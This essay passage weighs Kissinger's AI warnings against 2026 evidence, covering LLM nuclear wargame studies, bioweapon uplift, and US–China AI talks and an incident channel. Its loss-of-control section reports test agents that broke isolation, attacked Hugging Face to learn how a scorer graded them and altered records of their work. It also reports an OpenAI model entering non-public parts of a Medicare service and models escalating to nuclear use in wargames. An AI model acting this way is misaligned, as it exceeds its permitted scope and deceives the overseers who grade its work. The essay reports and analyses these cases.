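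GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in all of its games with a deadline and in 17 percent of those without one. The dispute over Taiwan lacks the tight timetables of 1914, but an AI adviser that became far more aggressive under a deadline could create some of the same haste. Payne cautions that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so he could not fully separate their effect from that of the rest of the scenario. He had also given the leaders temperaments, and one of them was unpredictable and tolerant of risk, so part of the aggression came from the roles he had assigned.

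Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, were not surprised that the models escalated. Models learn strategy from published texts, and the classic works on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve. Much less has been published on how to accept defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence requires it, and discuss their doubts in private. Panda and Reddie conclude that we can learn something about language models from such games, but little about how people would behave. This is a fair objection to using Payne's results to predict human crises, but it does less to address Kissinger's worry, which was about the machines. An AI adviser that had learned strategy from other countries' public threats would be a poor guide to what their leaders would do.

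Models look much more restrained when they answer single questions. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, put 151 scenarios to eight models and collected about 380,000 answers. Every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of its answers about escalation, but they chose nuclear threats in 8 to 22 percent of answers, depending on the model.

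Part of the difference from Payne's results comes from the length of his games, which averaged nearly 16 turns. A 2 percent chance of a nuclear strike in each of 16 independent turns gives a 28 percent chance of at least one. That is still far below the 64 to 86 percent in the table. The rest of the difference presumably comes from facing an opponent who also escalates and from the design of the game.

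Jensen and colleagues also found that the models were inconsistent. When they put the same escalation question to a model five times, it gave the same answer every time in only 43 percent of cases. In 24 percent, its answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. For a government that relies on one answer, this may be as serious as aggression. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Human control gives some protection against a machine launching missiles, but less against bad advice to the people making those decisions.

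### Pandemics and biological weapons

The best recent survey of the evidence on pandemics is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. In 2025 several companies released models with stronger safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. The safeguards were a precaution, as the companies had not shown that a novice could build a weapon with a model's help.

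Better evidence is hard to get. ASIS International quotes the report's warning that researchers who study how AI helps with weapons development, or publish their findings, may break national security laws or treaties. Even with expert instructions from a model, people would still face practical obstacles, such as getting the materials and doing the laboratory work. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks and Safeguards* describes substantial uncertainty about how much AI raises the risk in practice.

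Specialised AI tools for biology pose a separate problem from chatbots. Of the best-performing ones, 23 percent have high potential for misuse, and most of those are fully open-source, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Only 3 percent of 375 such tools have any safeguards. Nobody can recall an open-source tool once people have downloaded copies.

So Kissinger was right to take the danger seriously, as AI companies now do. But the evidence is about people misusing AI, and it doesn't support the idea that machines might start a pandemic on their own.

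### Loss of control

In July 2026 OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test on tens of thousands of AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks by themselves. The company had meant to keep the agents apart, but according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Many of the agents had received impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for a way to cheat. They attacked mainly to learn how an automated scorer graded their work, even though they recognised that this was outside their assignment.

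This is good evidence for part of what Kissinger feared, because AI systems pursued a goal past the limits people had set and organised themselves to do it. It is not evidence that machines refuse to be shut off. The attack faded after a large share of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, for reasons the investigators could not establish, and METR describes no agent that fought to keep running. Some agents even gave up their own runs to collect information for the others. This lack of resistance is not very comforting, though, because switching off any one agent would not have stopped their common project.

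The incident has less to do with Kissinger's idea that machines would shape their advice. Many agents sought to alter the records of their own work, and some managed to on a small scale, but they did it to fool the scorer. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, wrote in a summary that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. The investigation did not cover whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. Bengio told Transformer in February 2026, before this incident, that several concerns, including early signs of deception, had been "only theoretical until this year". An AI adviser that misleads a government to protect itself is still hypothetical.

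### Objections

Kissinger admitted that he was relying on scientists who believed machines might refuse to be shut off, saying that "they know more than I do". This is a weak basis for such a large claim, because other scientists who also knew more than he did thought it far-fetched. But he had to trust somebody on the technical question, and his own contribution was about how governments would behave if the danger was real. Readers no longer have to rely on the scientists' word, since they can look at incidents like the one in July 2026.

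Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made a broader objection in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity and the internet and expect its effects to take decades, because organisations change slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. People would have time to adapt and would stay in control. The pledges by nuclear states to keep humans in charge fit this view well. If armed forces adopt AI slowly and carefully, an AI adviser is unlikely to become indispensable to them soon.

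The objection is weaker against the other dangers. A hacker or a terrorist can use a new model without waiting for society to reorganise itself, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so while they were still being tested. Governments may also adopt AI faster than hospitals or banks if they think a rival is about to get ahead. Defenders get the new models too, as Narayanan and Kapoor could reply, but defenders are often the slow organisations the two describe.

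Talk of an AI race may also speed it up. If American officials hear that AI is as decisive as nuclear weapons and that China is close behind, they have a reason to hurry, and Chinese officials who see them hurrying have a reason to do the same. Kissinger's defenders can answer that the race had already begun when he spoke, since Washington had restricted chip sales seven months earlier, and that he was asking for restraint. But he bears some responsibility, because his 2019 argument against trying to halt AI gave anyone who believed it a reason to speed up. The nuclear comparison is safer when used to stress what both countries could lose, as Kissinger usually used it in 2023.

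### How people received the AI claims

The press took the claims seriously and seldom examined them. The Economist made AI one of three themes in its podcast about the interview. In Fortune, Bove moved within a few paragraphs from pandemics to layoffs caused by ChatGPT and then to artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches human abilities. He linked Kissinger's remark about shutdown to artificial general intelligence, though Kissinger did not use that term in the passages Bove quoted.

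Some critics had dismissed Kissinger's views on AI years before the interview. The Week's *Henry Kissinger is a boring old fraud*, a response to his 2018 essay, called him an "incompetent flimflam artist" and complained that readers didn't really learn anything from the essay. In June 2023, Soliman, who directed the technology programme at the Middle East Institute in Washington, defended Kissinger in The National Interest. He rejected the suggestion that Kissinger was attaching himself to a fashionable topic and praised his grasp of what AI would mean for politics and human reason. Soliman did not discuss pandemics or shutdown, so his praise is not evidence that Kissinger was right about them.

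On 30 May 2023, less than two weeks after the interview, hundreds of AI scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement confirms Kissinger's claim that many leading scientists held such views, though it does not prove that the risk is large, and nothing suggests that he inspired it.

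When China's foreign ministry answered questions about the interview in May 2023, it did not mention AI. By November 2026, the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, had published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI improves itself, could threaten human survival. The essay does not commit the government to anything, but it expressed in official Chinese writing a fear very close to the one Kissinger had described to The Economist.

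## His call for US–China talks on AI, and what followed

Kissinger wanted the leaders of the United States and China to talk privately about how dangerous their rivalry had become, and in October 2023 he proposed that they have a similar conversation about AI. By late 2026 the two governments had agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, but they had accepted almost no limits on the technology.

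### What he proposed in May 2023

According to NEWS.am, Kissinger wanted the American president to tell Xi at their next summit that "the two greatest dangers to peace right now are us two", since both countries could destroy humanity. He hoped the president would open with this rather than a list of grievances. The two countries would then practise restraint without announcing it. Re: Russia adds that a small group of advisers would stay in direct contact to keep the dispute over Taiwan from escalating. Kissinger warned that this might fail, so he wanted the United States to have enough military strength to cope if it did.

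Leaders have a good reason not to announce restraint. A president who publicly gives something up looks weak at home. Holding back quietly avoids this, and the president can stop if the other side doesn't respond. Each step is small enough to risk, and confidence can grow gradually. But the other government may not notice, or may think its rival merely lacked an opportunity. The advisers could help by explaining in private what their governments had chosen not to do.

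Little of this was specifically about AI. In these accounts, AI is a reason for the US and China to talk soon, but Taiwan is the main topic. NEWS.am's account doesn't mention AI.

### The article with Graham Allison

Kissinger and Allison (2023) developed the proposal in *The Path to AI Arms Control*, published in Foreign Affairs on 13 October 2023. They suggested that Biden and Xi meet privately around the Asia-Pacific summit in San Francisco that November. Each leader would explain how he personally judged the risks of AI, what his country was doing to prevent catastrophic uses, and how it kept its companies from exporting risks. A group of American and Chinese scientists would then prepare the next round of talks, following the model of Track II diplomacy, in which people chosen for their judgement meet without formally representing their governments.

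Kissinger and Allison thought the United States and China had little time to agree on guidelines for AI. Only these two countries could train the most sophisticated models, so two governments could set guidelines that would later require the agreement of many more. Nuclear arms control had taken decades, but they thought restraints on AI had to come before countries built it into their security systems.

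They dismissed three bolder ideas: Elon Musk's six-month pause, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal to abolish AI, and Gary Marcus's call for a global governmental body. They argued that each would require leading states to give up sovereignty, and that no great power had ever forgone a technology that a rival might use to threaten its survival. The nearest thing to a counterexample is Nixon's decision to renounce biological weapons in 1969, when Kissinger was his national security adviser and the Soviet Union had such weapons. But the United States could still retaliate with nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union went on to violate the 1972 ban on a large scale. A great power can apparently give up a weapon it doesn't think it needs, but AI companies and generals are unlikely to see AI that way.

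Their rejection of a global body is also in some tension with their long-term aim of an international agency comparable to the International Atomic Energy Agency. The two are compatible because that agency inspects civilian nuclear material but not the arsenals of the recognised nuclear powers. But an AI agency built the same way would have little authority over the most advanced American and Chinese models, which were the ones that worried them.

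### Could limits on AI work?

Kissinger and Allison conceded that limits on AI are much harder to verify than limits on warheads. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) concluded that a ban on all military uses of AI is probably infeasible because AI has so many civilian uses. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, agreed that AI is difficult to control but thought governments could already take steps to make later agreements more likely to succeed.

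How easily an agreement can be checked depends on what it limits. A cap on the computing power used to train a model is among the easier limits to check, because large data centres are hard to hide, but it goes out of date as training methods improve. If they became twice as efficient every year, after three years a laboratory could build the same model with an eighth of the computing power and stay under a cap that would once have stopped it. A promise to keep humans in charge of certain decisions is far harder to check, because it concerns software and procedures inside secret command systems, which could change after an inspection without the inspector knowing.

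Exchanges of safety methods need less checking, because a government can test a method before relying on it and loses little if its rival withholds some. According to Kissinger and Allison, Washington and Moscow told each other how they guarded their nuclear weapons because each would be in danger if terrorists stole the other's.

Even limits that both sides obey can favour one of them. Suppose the United States is six months ahead and the two countries agree never to build models above a certain level of capability. The United States reaches that level first and has to stop, so China catches up six months later. Suppose instead that both agree to work at half speed. The gap in capability stays the same, but China now needs a year to reach the current American level. A ceiling therefore helps the country that is behind, while an equal slowdown preserves the lead but would be harder to verify.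 Talks that set no limits favour neither side, unless one uses them to stall or to demand better access to chips.

The Strategist's *AI, arms control and the new cold war*, a reply to Kissinger and Allison, doubted that Beijing would help Washington stop the spread of dangerous AI while American export controls targeted China. This is a serious objection to any deal that requires China to restrain itself, but it does not rule out talks. The United States and its allies restricted technology sales to the Soviet Union throughout the Cold War, and the two superpowers still agreed on nuclear limits.

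Governments can bind AI companies through legislation, but in 2023 the American government relied mainly on a voluntary pledge by seven companies. Kissinger and Allison wanted a national commission to propose mandatory safeguards, such as stress tests for extreme risks before a company releases a model. China already required companies to register many chatbots with the authorities before offering them to the public. Without comparable powers, an American president could promise Beijing only what the companies were prepared to do anyway.

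### Talking without trust

Kissinger and Allison thought rivals could talk without first trusting each other. While still competing for superiority, the Soviet Union and the United States agreed not to interfere with each other's surveillance and to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Each agreement served both countries' interests. FIIA's *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* argues that similar pragmatism could reduce the risks of AI, but points out that several major nuclear treaties have collapsed.

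An agreement can be useful even if a party cheats. *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* cites the ban on biological weapons, which probably made them much less important even though the Soviet Union violated it. Only Syria has recently claimed to possess such weapons, and scientists cannot admit to working on them. The comparison is somewhat too favorable to AI arms control, because most governments had little use for biological weapons, while every government wants AI.

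### Talks under Biden, 2023–2024

In July 2023, two months after the interview, Kissinger flew to Beijing and met Xi. The State Department said he was travelling privately and did not represent the American government. He also met the defence minister, Li Shangfu, who was under American sanctions and had refused to meet his American counterpart a month earlier because of them. The trip was a sign that Beijing wanted to talk to Americans, but it also let Chinese leaders pick one friendlier than those in office.

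Biden and Xi met near San Francisco on 15 November 2023, two weeks before Kissinger died. They met on the occasion that he and Allison had suggested, and agreed that their governments would hold talks about the risks of advanced AI.

The talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The American team came from the White House and the State Department, and China's foreign ministry led the Chinese delegation. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. The two sides issued no joint statement and did not hold a second round before Biden left office.

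In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the first substantive point on AI that the two leaders had agreed on. It required little of them, since neither was known to be planning anything else and neither could verify the other's compliance. But both powers publicly accepted the same limit, which was a very small example of what Kissinger meant by legitimacy.

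### Trump and Xi in 2026

Trump and Xi discussed AI regulation in Beijing in May 2026 and agreed to start talks between their governments, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). The sociologist Junmin Wang, writing in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, called the summit "almost unfruitful" on science and technology.

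Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng held the next talks in New York on 20 September, to discuss trade. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) had only one sentence on AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that Bessent had proposed a way for the governments to alert each other to AI incidents, and that American controls on chip exports were kept off the agenda.

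Some reports called this the first US–China dialogue on AI, although the Geneva meeting had taken place more than two years earlier. China's commerce ministry described the New York talks more narrowly, as the first held under the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The Washington Examiner called them the first under the Trump administration. Both descriptions are consistent with the earlier Geneva meeting. The important change is that the treasury secretary, Bessent, led for the United States in New York, whereas diplomats and security officials had led in Geneva. Bessent is closer to Trump's trade bargaining, which may keep AI on the leaders' agenda but also exposes the AI talks to disputes over tariffs.

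Xi then paid a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Each government published a list of results, and both lists contain the same two commitments on AI: a standing dialogue on risks and benefits, and an incident channel. The channel is a direct line for one government to warn the other of a serious AI accident or misuse.

The wording differs slightly. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), refers to a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents". China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) has "AI" in both places, although the White House claimed that the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as CBS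 News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for AI far beyond human ability, and in that sense the American text would cover hardly any incidents. But Trump prefers the word as a name for AI, so the two texts probably mean the same thing. The next exchange would occur "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one.

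Trump did not want the dialogue to lead to new restrictions. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that, when asked about regulating advanced AI, he intended to "leave it exactly where it is" and named the Department of Justice as the main guardrail. Xi called for AI to remain under human control. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the meeting had produced "no specific new AI developments", perhaps because Bessent had already proposed the channel the weekend before.

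The Chinese list also included a promise by the two armed forces to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. In ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026), Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management as an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized".

### What the incident channel could do

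The governments have not publicly settled most of the channel's design. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents were serious enough to report. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that it is also not known who would staff the line or what should happen after an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche's argument in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria one country could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

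A numerical example shows how a channel might prevent this mistake. Suppose an American AI agent breaks into a Chinese government network, and Beijing thinks there is a 40 percent chance that such a break-in is deliberate. Suppose Washington would send a warning after 90 percent of accidents and, as a cover story, after 20 percent of deliberate attacks. Beijing should then lower its estimate of the chance that the break-in was deliberate to about 13 percent if it receives a warning, and raise it to about 84 percent if it doesn't.

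Silence therefore becomes dangerous once a channel exists, and a government can only warn about accidents it knows about. In June 2026, during an internal exercise at the company, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service. Australia's government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). If something similar happened to a Chinese ministry and the company took as long to tell Washington, the channel could make matters worse than having no channel. To avoid this, the American government would need to require companies to report serious incidents quickly.

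In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that the two countries need a habit of talking before they face an emergency. This seems right, because officials who have handled minor alerts together would be quicker to recognise an unusual one. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested beginning with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, but warned that distrust could get in the way.

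### The round due in November

Bessent said on 10 November that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen that month would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgement in command. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a news report on Bessent's speech, reports that in September Trump had been reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

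Chinese commentators wanted firmer rules. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, proposed that the two countries first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They would then settle which incidents to report, how soon, what information to share, and what to do when a country failed to report. The commentary also called for other countries to have a voice. It quoted California state senator Jerry McNerney, who thought his state could move first if Washington was slow.

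Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during that year's Asia-Pacific summit. They agreed to draw up an action plan for overall relations between their countries, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). They remained divided on AI, with Trump opposing global rules that might constrain the technology and Xi urging the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

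Bessent told CNBC the next day that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Such an agreement would go well beyond the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) attributes the claim to Bessent, and "involved" could mean anything from approving each strike to switching the system on.

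It is unclear whether the AI dialogue met in November. Two days before the summit, the governments had set no separate date for it, and on 24 November a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next round as planned for that month. Neither government appears to have announced a separate round or any rules for the incident channel. The Shenzhen meeting may have taken the place of the dialogue. In the Caixin article, Gilad Abiri proposed that the talks next cover what developers must do before releasing a system, which is close to the stress tests Kissinger and Allison had recommended.

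### How this compares with what Kissinger wanted

| Kissinger's proposal | The position by late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| The president opens by calling the two countries the greatest dangers to peace | No public sign of this, though Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 |
| Both countries practise restraint without announcing it | A trade truce, but also new American curbs on AI chips |
| A small group of advisers stays in direct contact | Bessent and He lead talks, and the governments have agreed on a standing AI dialogue |
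| Confidence grows gradually | A few modest commitments since 2023, with no published way to check them |
| The United States stays strong in case talks fail | Trump resists rules that might cost America its lead |
| American and Chinese scientists advise the leaders (with Allison) | No official group announced |
| An international agency oversees AI in the longer run (with Allison) | Trump opposes global regulation |

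Direct contact between the two presidents is the closest match to Kissinger's proposal. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, counted three meetings and five phone calls between Trump and Xi from the start of Trump's second term to late September 2026, and called this contact the most valuable asset in the relationship, according to Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). Such contact is fragile if it depends on these two men. The Geneva talks lapsed when a new president took office, and the dialogue agreed in September could end the same way.

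Restraint is harder to judge, because Kissinger wanted it to be unannounced and outsiders cannot easily see what a government has decided not to do. The visible evidence is mixed. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the new chip curbs and an unfinished tariff deal to test the goodwill from Shenzhen.

There is no good evidence that Kissinger brought any of this about. Biden and Xi agreed to AI talks a month after he and Allison proposed them, at the summit named in the proposal, but that summit was the obvious occasion and many other people were asking for such talks. Officials may well have heard the idea from Kissinger and Allison, who wrote that they had discussed it with scientists in both governments. A year later, in *National Insecurity of AI*, Allison (2024) recommended their article as a starting point for learning from the history of nuclear weapons.
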